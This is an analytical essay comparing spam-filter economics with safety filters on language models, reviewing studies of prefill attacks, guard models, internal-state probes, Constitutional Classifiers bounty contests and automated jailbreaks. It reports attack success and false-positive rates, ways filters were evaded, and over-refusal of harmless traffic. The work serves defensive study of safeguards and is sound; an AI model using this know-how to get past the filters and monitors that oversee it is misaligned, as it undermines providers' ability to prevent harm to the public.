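A spammer could buy domains in bulk for less than a dollar each and rent hosting from $30 a month, but opening a merchant account for card payments took days or weeks. When Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, many sales programmes changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. They proposed that Western banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. A bank could update a blacklist of those banks faster than a spammer could find a new account, whereas with hosting and domains the spammer usually had the advantage.

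### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Some of these defenses are also available to providers of hosted language models, who can keep a record of each account, limit requests and close accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. Two others are mostly missing, because people rarely report a harmful answer they asked for, and someone who wants an answer for personal use has nothing to sell and so needs no merchant account.

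The economics differ even more. A spammer needs millions of deliveries to make a sale, so a filter that stops nearly all of them can ruin the business without being perfect. Someone attacking a language model may want only one harmful answer. Gmail missed Storm's pharmacy spam about once in 15,000 attempts. If a filter on model output missed harmful answers equally rarely, and each attempt was independent, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one. By comparison, 10,000 of Storm's emails earned about eight cents. A provider that closes accounts quickly would prevent most of the attacker's attempts, so the attacker's chances depend heavily on how hard it is to get new accounts.

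Mail services can also tolerate mistakes. Some 15 million unwanted messages may get past Gmail every day, but its 2.5 billion users still find email worth using because most of those messages take only a moment of their attention. A filter meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon has no such margin for error, because one missed answer could do more harm than all of that day's spam.

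## Experiments: fixed guard models given prefilled text

Testing a guard model on prefilled text without retraining it is the closest language-model equivalent of running an old spam filter on later mail. The tests below use prefills that weren't written to evade the guard, so the results show only whether fixed guards miss prefilled text before an attacker adapts to them.

### Guards that read the request and a long prefill

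Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. To get long harmful answers, which well-trained models rarely write, they fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard collections of harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and they used the first 500 tokens of each as a prefill.

Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, received each request with its prefill and continued the text. The researchers searched the first 50 tokens of this continuation for a refusal. Two guard models, Meta's Llama-Guard-4-12B and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, received only the same request and prefill, not Gemma's continuation, and either blocked them or let them through. The last column of the table gives results for a probe, a small classifier that takes Gemma's internal state as input.

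| Collection of requests | Gemma refused | Llama Guard blocked | Granite Guardian blocked | Probe blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 94.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 93.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 94.9% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The prefill removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals, but the weaker guard still blocked more than 90% of attempts. The guards did much better than a version of Gemma trained with Qi and colleagues' method to return to a refusal partway through an answer. That version refused only 47% to 61% of the time.

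When the researchers asked Gemma whether the text it had supposedly just written was harmful, its answers would have blocked 95.0% to 99.2% of the attempts. The prefill therefore changed what Gemma wrote next much more than it changed Gemma's ability to recognise harm. This supports the earlier argument that a prefill acts on the answering model and does not in itself help text evade a filter.

The test was easy for the guards because each prefill contained 500 tokens of a detailed harmful answer in plain language. An attacker who can supply such a passage already has about a seventh of an average answer. A more typical prefill is a sentence or two and may contain nothing harmful, in which case a guard that reads only the request and the prefill has to rely almost entirely on the request.

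JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so Llama Guard missed nine of them, even though nobody had designed the prefill to evade it. An attacker who knew which nine could send them with the same prefill. For the other 91, sending the same text again would normally produce the same classification, so the attacker would have to change the request or the prefill. Zhang and colleagues did not test such changes, and the spam results depend on them.

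They did test the guards on requests that automatic methods had rewritten to get past the answering model. A guard checked each answer every 25 tokens. On 50 AdvBench requests, an average of 9% to 14% of attempts got past Llama Guard, depending on the answering model, and at most 2.5% got past Granite Guardian. Llama Guard's figure is higher than its 5.4% miss rate on prefilled AdvBench requests, even though it had more chances to flag each answer. Rewriting may have disguised the topic, which a prefill does not do. But the scoring counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse and the guard didn't flag the answer, even if the answer contained nothing harmful, so the true miss rate was probably lower.

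*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) similarly concludes that researchers who test models without their filters may overestimate how well attacks work in practice. For nearly every jailbreak technique in that study, at least one filter could detect it. A provider could therefore catch more attacks by blocking any exchange that at least one of several filters flags, but it would also block every harmless exchange that any of them wrongly flags.

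### False positives on ordinary answers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the guards on answers to harmless questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, Llama Guard flagged 13.2% of answers and Granite Guardian flagged 3.1%. Llama Guard also flagged 7.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 6.7% on a set of programming tasks, but no more than 0.6% on two sets of mathematics problems. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts are written to sound dangerous, Granite Guardian flagged more answers than Llama Guard, 8.6% compared with 1.3%.

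The 13.2% false-positive rate is not directly comparable with the 91% to 95% of harmful prefills that Llama Guard blocked, because the guard checked each prefill once, after 500 tokens, but checked the harmless answers repeatedly. A single flag on a harmless answer counted as a false positive. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, an answer checked 14 times would have a 13% chance of at least one. Checks of the same answer are not independent, but repeating them can still produce a high false-positive rate even when each check is rarely wrong. Repeated checks would also catch more harmful text, so a fair comparison would run the guard the same way in both tests.

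The false positive rate also depends on which harmless text is tested. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of only 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on a different set of benign prompts. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 wrongful blocks and a 13.2% rate would mean 132,000. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding whether to use the guard.

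That traffic would include harmless prefills on any service that accepts them. The rates from Zhang and colleagues come from the model's normal answers, so they do not measure how often a guard would flag a developer's prefill, such as an opening brace or the first line of a story.

### A fixed probe inside the answering model

The probe is also a static filter, since its rule does not change after training, but it reads the answering model's internal state instead of the text. At intervals during an answer, the software inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, where safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse. The software passes the model's internal values at that marker to a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs much as the early spam filters did. If the result indicates harm, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it removes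 the marker and the model continues.

The probe blocked at least 99.7% of the attempts in every collection and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the answers in any harmless set. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the harmful training examples and the test prefills both came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless training examples came from other sources. The probe could have done well partly by recognising how one model writes.

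In *J-Anchor*, which proposes a rival defense, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested the same method on prefills from a different source. They gave four open models 500-token openings from an uncensored version of Gemma 3 27B. Without a defense, 82% to 94% of attempts produced a harmful continuation. With the original probes, which exist for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the rate was at most 2.5%. Yang and colleagues had to train new probes for Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B with the original code, and 1.0% to 8.9% of attempts succeeded. The writing style of one GPT model therefore cannot explain most of the probe's success, though the near-perfect results did not carry over to every model.

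Yang and colleagues also replaced the long prefill with one short opening that only promised an answer, which is closer to how an attacker would use a prefill. The opening was the same for every request and contained no harmful detail, so the model had to write all of the harmful text itself. Between 54% and 89% of these attempts succeeded without a defense, and at most 4.8% succeeded with the probe, which is a fixed classifier.

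It is much less clear how many harmless answers the probe would block, because the estimate depends heavily on which model judges the refusals. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 on harmless prompts from XSTest. With WildGuard, another guard model, as the judge, the refusal rate rose from 12.0% without the probe to 60.4% with it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, as the judge, it rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

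A probe needs less computation than a separate guard because it reuses calculations the answering model has already made. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds per check, whatever the length of the answer. A guard model of similar size has to process the whole text again, which took nearly half a second for a 10,000-token answer. The difference matters most to a provider that wants to check answers as they are being generated.

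### Monitors that read only the prompt

A monitor can also ignore the answer. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. A language model of this kind processes text in order, so later tokens cannot change the values already computed for earlier ones. Because a prefill comes after the prompt, it cannot change the monitor's input, and the monitor is immune to prefilling by construction.

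Kwon's experiments instead measured how well such a monitor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, a one-line prefill cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The prompts the model now complied with had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for ordinary harmless instructions. The probe flagged all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Kwon found the same pattern in small models from two other families and in a 14-billion-parameter model.

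These figures depend on where the prompts came from. The probe was trained on AdvBench, whose harmful requests are worded similarly. It gave such requests an average score of 0.97, but unsafe prompts from XSTest, which are worded differently, averaged only 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5. The two sets also differ in content, which may explain some of the drop. When Kwon trained the probe on harmful prompts from several sources, it caught more of them, but it also wrongly flagged 64% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 12%.

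A monitor that reads only the prompt cannot be evaded through the prefill. But an attacker also controls the prompt, as completely as a spammer controls a message, so such a monitor works under conditions much closer to those in which word-counting filters failed.

Yang and colleagues' own defense starts with a check of this kind. The check measures signals of harm and refusal in the model's internal state just before the prefill, and the defense intervenes only if they are strong enough. On Qwen3.5-4B, the check responded to all 100 harmful requests in one test. When three automatic methods each rewrote the requests, it responded to between 89 and 99 of them, depending on the method. The methods targeted the undefended model, so the check missed some requests even though no one was trying to evade it.

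### Guard models as judges of success

Many studies of prefilling use guard models to score attacks, not to block them. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* found that nearly all of the models tested gave a harmful answer to almost every harmful request with at least one of 115 prefills. This result concerns the models' refusals and isn't evidence that filters fail, because a guard model judged which answers were harmful.

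Two guard models scored each response. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the response would help someone cause harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. In the survey's main results, an attack succeeded only if the rating was at least 4 and the label was "harmful". A provider using either guard as a response filter, with the same settings and text, would therefore have blocked every attack that the survey counted as a success.

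Suppose that 100 responses are harmful, that each guard detects 90 of them, and that the guards' errors are independent. The survey would count about 81 successes, the responses that both guards detect. If an attacker got the same 100 answers in a form that Qwen3Guard does not detect at all, the survey would count none. The rule gives a cautious lower estimate of how often models comply, as the researchers intended, but it counts a harmful response that a guard misses the same way as a refusal. The survey's success rate therefore does not separate out the missed responses, which someone studying filters would need to find.

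The researchers checked some verdicts by hand and found errors in both directions, but too few to change the overall trends. A few missed harmful answers matter more to a provider whose filter has to stop an attacker who gets 115 attempts at each request than to a study of whether models refuse.

Some prefills also made text harder to read, for example by inserting distracting characters. The researchers automatically cleaned the outputs before scoring them, which helped the guards classify answers as harmful or harmless more accurately. A response filter on a live service would receive the uncleaned text unless its operator added the same step.

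In the survey, the guards received the request and the continuation but not the prefill, so that a harmful opening would not influence the score. Zhang and colleagues gave their guards the request and the prefill but not the continuation. The survey's high rate of successful attacks is compatible with the high rate of blocking in the other study, because the survey measured whether models continue, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether guards recognise a harmful passage that is already there. Neither study measured how a guard performs on the full exchange of request, prefill and continuation, which is what a prompt-response filter should receive.

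Two fixed judges can disagree about prefilled outputs even when nobody is trying to evade them. In Yang and colleagues' test with long prefills and no defense, a classifier from the HarmBench project counted between 82% and 94% of attempts as successful, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash counted between 96% and 99%. The widest gap was on AdvBench requests to Qwen3.5-4B, where the rates were 83% and 98%. Either the older classifier missed about 15 harmful continuations in every 100, which would be a substantial miss rate, or the newer model flagged some harmless ones.

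### Comparing the prefill with the prompt

A filter can also check whether the prefill is suspicious given the prompt. A hosted service receives the prefill as a separate part of the request, so it only has to work out what the prefill is for. A promise to give full instructions is harmless after a question about baking bread, but looks suspicious after a request that the model would normally refuse.

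One way to tell a prefill attack from a harmless prefill is to compare the model's inclination to refuse before and after the prefill. Yang and colleagues tracked internal signals of refusal and harm through each token of a prefill. Both signals weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests by the end. A harmless request with a prefilled brace should not produce this pattern, because the model has no strong inclination to refuse it before the prefill.

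Yang and colleagues used the pattern to correct the model's answers rather than block them. Their method sets a target for refusal from signals recorded just before the prefill, then pushes the model's internal state back towards that target whenever refusal weakens. Across four models, at most 5.0% of attacks with the short prefill and 11.5% of those with the long one succeeded against it.

In a variant of the method, the researchers gave every request on Qwen3.5-4B the same target. Attacks with long prefills still succeeded no more than 1.3% of the time, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 6.4% to 42.0%. Taking the individual prompt into account therefore mainly reduced false positives and had little effect on security. A filter that only flags answers might not benefit as much.

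Such a comparison would also confuse attackers with developers who use a prefill to get around an unnecessary refusal, because both produce the same fall in the refusal signal. Only an independent judgement of whether the request is harmful can separate them.

Another possible cue is whether the prefill reads like the model's own writing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether models notice that someone else has written part of their answer. The prefills they used contradicted a model's stated preferences but were not harmful. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these prefills as foreign and never wrongly identified its own text as foreign. A mismatch in style most affected whether models flagged a prefill, while a mismatch with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

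A detection rate of 35% is too low for a filter, and text the model didn't write is usually innocent on a service that invites developers to supply it. In the terms of the 2004 game, style is also a poor feature to rely on, because an attacker can probably change it easily without defeating the prefill's purpose. The fall in the refusal signal should be harder to disguise, since a prefill works by weakening refusal.

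## Contests between adaptive attackers and prompt-response filters

In the guard-model tests, each prefill stayed the same regardless of the filter's output. Real attackers change their approach after a failure, so some developers have invited people to attack their filters and keep adjusting their attacks until they succeed or give up. In these contests, adaptive attackers face a fixed filter, the same situation in which Lowd and Meek's spam filters failed.

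### An early filter that read both sides

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) took on a deliberately narrow problem, stopping a language model from helping someone build a bomb. They began with five existing filters and 321 known jailbreaks, and measured what share of harmless requests each filter would have to refuse to block every successful attack. That share was zero for all five filters against the known jailbreaks, but rose to between 31% and 100% against an attack the researchers designed to target the filters.

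The fixed filters did perfectly on recorded attacks but badly against an attacker who had planned around them, as naive Bayes did with spam. Two of the five, both versions of Llama Guard 2, read the prompt and the answer together, so doing that was not enough to protect them.

Wang and colleagues then built their own prompt-response filter, which they called a transcript classifier. It gave GPT-4o the whole exchange and a checklist to reason through. It blocked the exchange if any item on the checklist raised a concern, or if GPT-4o's reply wasn't in the expected format. This filter withstood the attack that had beaten the other five. Visitors to a public challenge page found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used what they learned to revise the filter's instructions.

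One of the 321 known jailbreaks still got past the filter every time. An operator would normally respond by lowering the threshold, but this filter gave only a yes or a no, so the only stricter setting was to refuse everything.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one filter for the prompt and another for the response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained both on examples that a language model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. After every token, the response filter estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. Its training minimised

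Σ loss(y, p(y = 1 | t_1 … t_k)), summed over every position k

where t_1 … t_k is the answer so far and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. When the estimate passed the threshold, the software stopped the answer.

A response filter may stop an answer only after the user has received something harmful. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the prompt and response filters together blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the response filter stopped the answer only after a harmful part had appeared. Adding these to the 330 answers that both filters missed gives a failure rate of about 4.5%.

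Separate filters can also miss attacks because a request can look harmless until the model starts to answer it, and an answer can look harmless without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found attacks that exploited each weakness. They replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the exchange again each time the model adds a batch of tokens. The software stores its work on the prompt and reuses it for every batch. The existing prompt filter also worked well when it received the response, so the new filter needed no special training.

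Later versions added a probe that reads the answering model's internal state. Its training had to deal with a problem that also matters for prefills. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one of them later becomes harmful. If training applies the final label at every position, it pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, as though the opening were suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave position t the weight

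w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum covers all positions. If the score is −4 in the opening and 3 in a harmful passage, a token in the opening has less than a thousandth of the weight of a token in the passage. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless and still react to what follows. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so the method penalises false positives heavily.

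A short prefill that only promises an answer is one such opening, so this training should suit prefilled outputs, although the experiments did not include any.

Detection can come even later when a filter scores a long task as it unfolds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit software vulnerabilities over up to 300 turns. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The benchmark did not include any efforts to evade the filter.

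### What the contests found

For the first contest, Sharma and colleagues asked testers to find a single method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

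The filters in that contest refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so their survival is weak evidence of how a filter that people could use would perform. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But researchers had prepared those attacks in advance, so the tests didn't measure how well the improved version resists people who adapt to it.

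One report in the contest seemed to describe a completely successful attack. The filter had classified the text correctly, but the system failed because a software error let testers receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues ran contests on four later systems. Testers faced eight questions and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the contest. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability (called a serious failure below) if it got the system to answer at least six of the eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

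| System | Guarded model | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single prompt-response filter | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage prompt-response filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
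| Final system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate filters got the model to answer all eight questions. Testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the single prompt-response filter got the model to answer all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The two-stage system saves computation by having a small filter read everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final system, the probe does the first reading and passes on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores as

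0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe with the larger filter helped because their mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two separate filters, as measured on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier contests.

The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would block 500 of them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious failure, after 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions.

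"No universal jailbreak" is a slightly generous description of this result, because it is true only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight questions. The paper's own definition is less strict and requires only that a jailbreak work consistently on a majority of the questions in a field. The one serious failure must have produced answers to six or seven of the eight.

### How much the comparison can support

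The prompt-response filter failed less than half as often per query as the separate filters, but the difference rests on very few events. Suppose the two systems really had the same failure rate. The prompt-response filter received 24.5% of their combined 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 failures had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15−k), for k = 0, 1 and 2

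which comes to about 0.25. A difference at least this favourable to the new filter would therefore turn up by luck about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval is correspondingly wide: the new filter's failure rate could be anything from a twentieth of the old one's to twice as high.

The rates of attacks that got answers to all eight questions differ even less. The separate filters let through 4 in 695,000 queries, or 5.8 per million, and the single prompt-response filter let through 1 in 226,000, or 4.4 per million. At the separate filters' rate, a contest of 198,000 queries would produce no such attack about 32% of the time, so the absence of any against the final system could also be luck.

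Pooling the three systems that read prompts and responses together gives somewhat stronger evidence. They had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, and the same test comparing them with the separate filters gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. But the filters and contests differed across the three systems. Before testing the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions.

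The calculation also wrongly treats queries as independent. A tester with a promising idea sends many variants of it, and testers of the final system averaged about 114 attempts an hour. Two serious failures may also share one idea. Accounting for this dependence would make the evidence weaker than the p-values indicate.

The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the filters. The difference in filter size is a bigger problem for the comparison. The new filter used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old response filter used a smaller one, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model and not from giving the filter the prompt.

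There is still good reason to expect the combined filter to do better, since it has information that each separate filter lacks. It also refused about half as much production traffic, so its lower failure rate did not come from being stricter. The contests are consistent with a real improvement but can't establish its size.

### Attackers with better tools

The two-stage system had the best record against universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get the model to answer every question. Testers sent it 569,000 queries without finding one. If they had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as for the separate filters, the chance of finding none would have been only about 4%. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

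When no one breaks a system in a contest, the result therefore shows only that the participants failed with the tools they had. A better-equipped attacker might still succeed. This also applies to the final system, which faced about a third as many queries.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers while learning only whether the filter had flagged each attempt. Lowd and Meek's proofs about such searches covered only linear filters, but this result shows that a search can also beat a neural filter.

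Attacks that do not adapt have been much less successful. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models judge the apparent successes. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost no effect, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adjusting. A provider that tested only with fixed attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

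Evasion can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that had evaded the separate filters on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first method and to 49% with the second. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its normal above-chance performance with the first method and about half with the second.

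The loss lowers G(a), the value of the answer in the attacker's payoff. The large difference between the two methods suggests that attackers can look for one with a smaller loss, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. The test used exam questions, and a given error rate might matter more to someone following a long technical procedure than to someone who wants a single fact.

### Whether the contests tested prefilling

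Testers in the contests on the four later systems had access to the guarded models through Anthropic's API, which at the time normally let customers write the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* shows how to do this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic removed the option only with the 4.6 models, which are newer than any model in these contests.

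Testers may still have been unable to prefill. Anthropic gave some of them a special version of the model to query, and a provider can disable a feature on such a version. Cunningham and colleagues never mention allowing or blocking prefilling. If testers did use it, its effect is mixed in with the effects of everything else they tried.

The contests therefore test prompt-response filters against people who mostly work through the prompt, and do not count as tests of prefilling. The prompt gives an attacker more control over the exchange than a prefill does, so a filter that withstands these attackers will probably withstand a prefill alone. A prefill combined with another method might still work better than either would separately.

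The filters' design gives some reason for optimism. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions for the first prompt filter, which was meant to judge both the user's and the assistant's turns, including partial responses. A filter with those instructions would judge a prefill as part of the exchange, provided the operator passed the prefill to the filter.

Anthropic found Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. This finding concerns the answering model's refusals rather than the filter, and the public interface blocks prefilled requests to models of this generation anyway. But it shows that a newer model can be more vulnerable to prefill attacks than an older one, so a provider cannot assume that progress in training will make the filter unnecessary.

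### Updating a filter after an attack

Providers can retrain a language-model filter on successful attacks, as Lowd and Meek did with their spam filters. The constitution makes retraining easier because an engineer can add a category to its list and have a language model write new training examples. Sharma and colleagues report that this let them respond quickly to weaknesses they noticed during development, without collecting examples by hand.

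A case from June 2026 shows how quickly safeguards can be bypassed and updated. Researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do.

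The 99% figure covers only the attack that the new filter was trained to stop, as did the recovery of Lowd and Meek's filters. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it expects people to find some narrower jailbreaks.

The updated filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later rewrote the constitution for its biology filter to allow more harmless uses, and retrained the filter so that it blocked far fewer of them. Anthropic also reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

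Repeated updates can reopen old gaps, as they did when SpamAssassin's developers stopped covering a kind of spam that had become rare. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which check whether a new filter that looks better overall has become worse against a particular kind of attack.

Anthropic also tries to anticipate attacks before release. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, it had automated attackers generate new evasions and added them to the training data over several rounds. This is close to Li and Vorobeychik's procedure for spam, and the effectiveness of both depends on how good the simulated attacker is.

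The same document gives an example of updating safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model reads. In a browser, 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded with the safeguards then in use, and none succeeded with updated safeguards across 129 test scenarios. Anthropic has replaced this set of attacks with stronger ones whenever newer models had largely learned to resist it, so some attacks may succeed again after the next replacement.

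All of this requires the provider to learn about successful attacks. Anthropic pays for some of this information through bounties and has opened a programme in which security researchers can report ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Bounties attract people who want the reward or the credit, but an attacker who wants to keep using a method will not report it.

Developers also have to judge which reported jailbreaks are real and how serious they are. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's release and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

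A reported attack may keep working for months. In July, a security researcher described several ways past Claude's protections. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December, the researcher complains that one still works and that the company does not answer emails. The complaint does not show whether the weakness is in a filter or in the model's own refusals. If it is in a filter, that filter has been static against this attack for about five months, even if Anthropic has updated it against others.

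## Estimates of attacker effort, and whether a filter must include them

All four of the later systems in Anthropic's contests eventually let a serious attack through, so the informative results were how many attempts and hours that took. It seems to follow that a filter has to account for the attacker's effort, but this could mean several things. The filter might use an estimate of that effort each time it classifies an exchange. Its designers might use the estimate to choose training examples and set the threshold. Or the estimate might matter only to whoever decides whether the filter is good enough to release.

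### Cost in the decision rule

The best argument for including estimates of attacker effort in the filter's decision rule is that, in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam game, a filter that did so withstood an attack that completely defeated plain naive Bayes.

Naive Bayes needed estimates of attacker effort because it classified a message by its words, and a spammer could add words without changing the offer. A guard model can classify a text by its meaning. If an exchange contains working instructions for a weapon, the filter should block it however long the attacker took to obtain them.

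Estimates of attacker effort could still help with exchanges that the filter can't interpret, such as an answer in an odd format, because attackers are more likely to use a format that takes little effort. But the filter needs only the rates at which attackers and honest users produce that format, and it can learn these from labelled examples without an estimate of effort. Deriving the attackers' rate from effort, as the 2004 filter did, would require searching through the texts an attacker might have started from, and ordinary language allows far too many of them.

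OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a working filter whose rule does not include attacker effort. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A second model then assigns each response to a category in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. Accounts that trigger the monitors too often can face stricter blocking or lose access. These penalties increase the effort an attack requires, but OpenAI does not have to estimate that effort to impose them.

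A filter that can recognise harmful content does not seem to need an estimate of attacker effort in its decision rule. Such an estimate is more plausibly needed when the content is disguised, although even then labelled examples may serve the same purpose.

### Cost in training and the threshold

Designers cannot train a filter on every possible alteration, so they have to decide which ones attackers are likely to use. Benfield and colleagues' spam filters did worst when the modelled attacker could alter emails most freely, which suggests that training on unrealistic attacks can make a filter worse. The right threshold also depends on how much effort an attack takes, because that affects how many people will attack.

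Providers can set a threshold without estimating attacker effort. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity filter, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the filter blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. In explaining the change, it cites greater confidence in catching harmful behaviour and the resulting false positives, but does not mention an estimate of attacker effort.

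An obvious objection to using attacker effort in training is that nobody knows how much effort each change takes. Attackers differ in skill and money, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that a classifier designed around the wrong effort estimates can do no better than chance in the worst case. One reply is that designers may only need to rank the possible changes from easy to hard and train against the easy ones first. Ordinary testing might even supply this ranking. Testers who are paid for results tend to find the easy attacks first, so a filter trained on their discoveries is trained mostly on easy attacks.

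The reply works when each change is enough to beat the filter by itself, but not when attackers combine changes. Suppose changes A and B get past a filter only together, while change C does so alone. If A and B take 1 unit of effort each and C takes 3, the attacker will use A and B. If C takes 1.5, the attacker will use C. C ranks as the hardest change in both cases, but the designer should prepare for a different attack in each.

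A ranking also cannot show whether the easiest attack is worth the effort, because that depends on the value of success. And it goes out of date when somebody automates a change that used to take hours. Designers do need some idea of which attacks are easy, but a rough one that they revise often may be as useful as a numerical estimate.

### How much work attacks have taken

The longest-running measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. For requests for help with biological misuse, it also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

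In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports an improvement in jailbreak resistance from 10 minutes to 7 hours of attacker effort, a factor of 42. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Times for the newest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours, depending on the company. A model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards for particular kinds of request.

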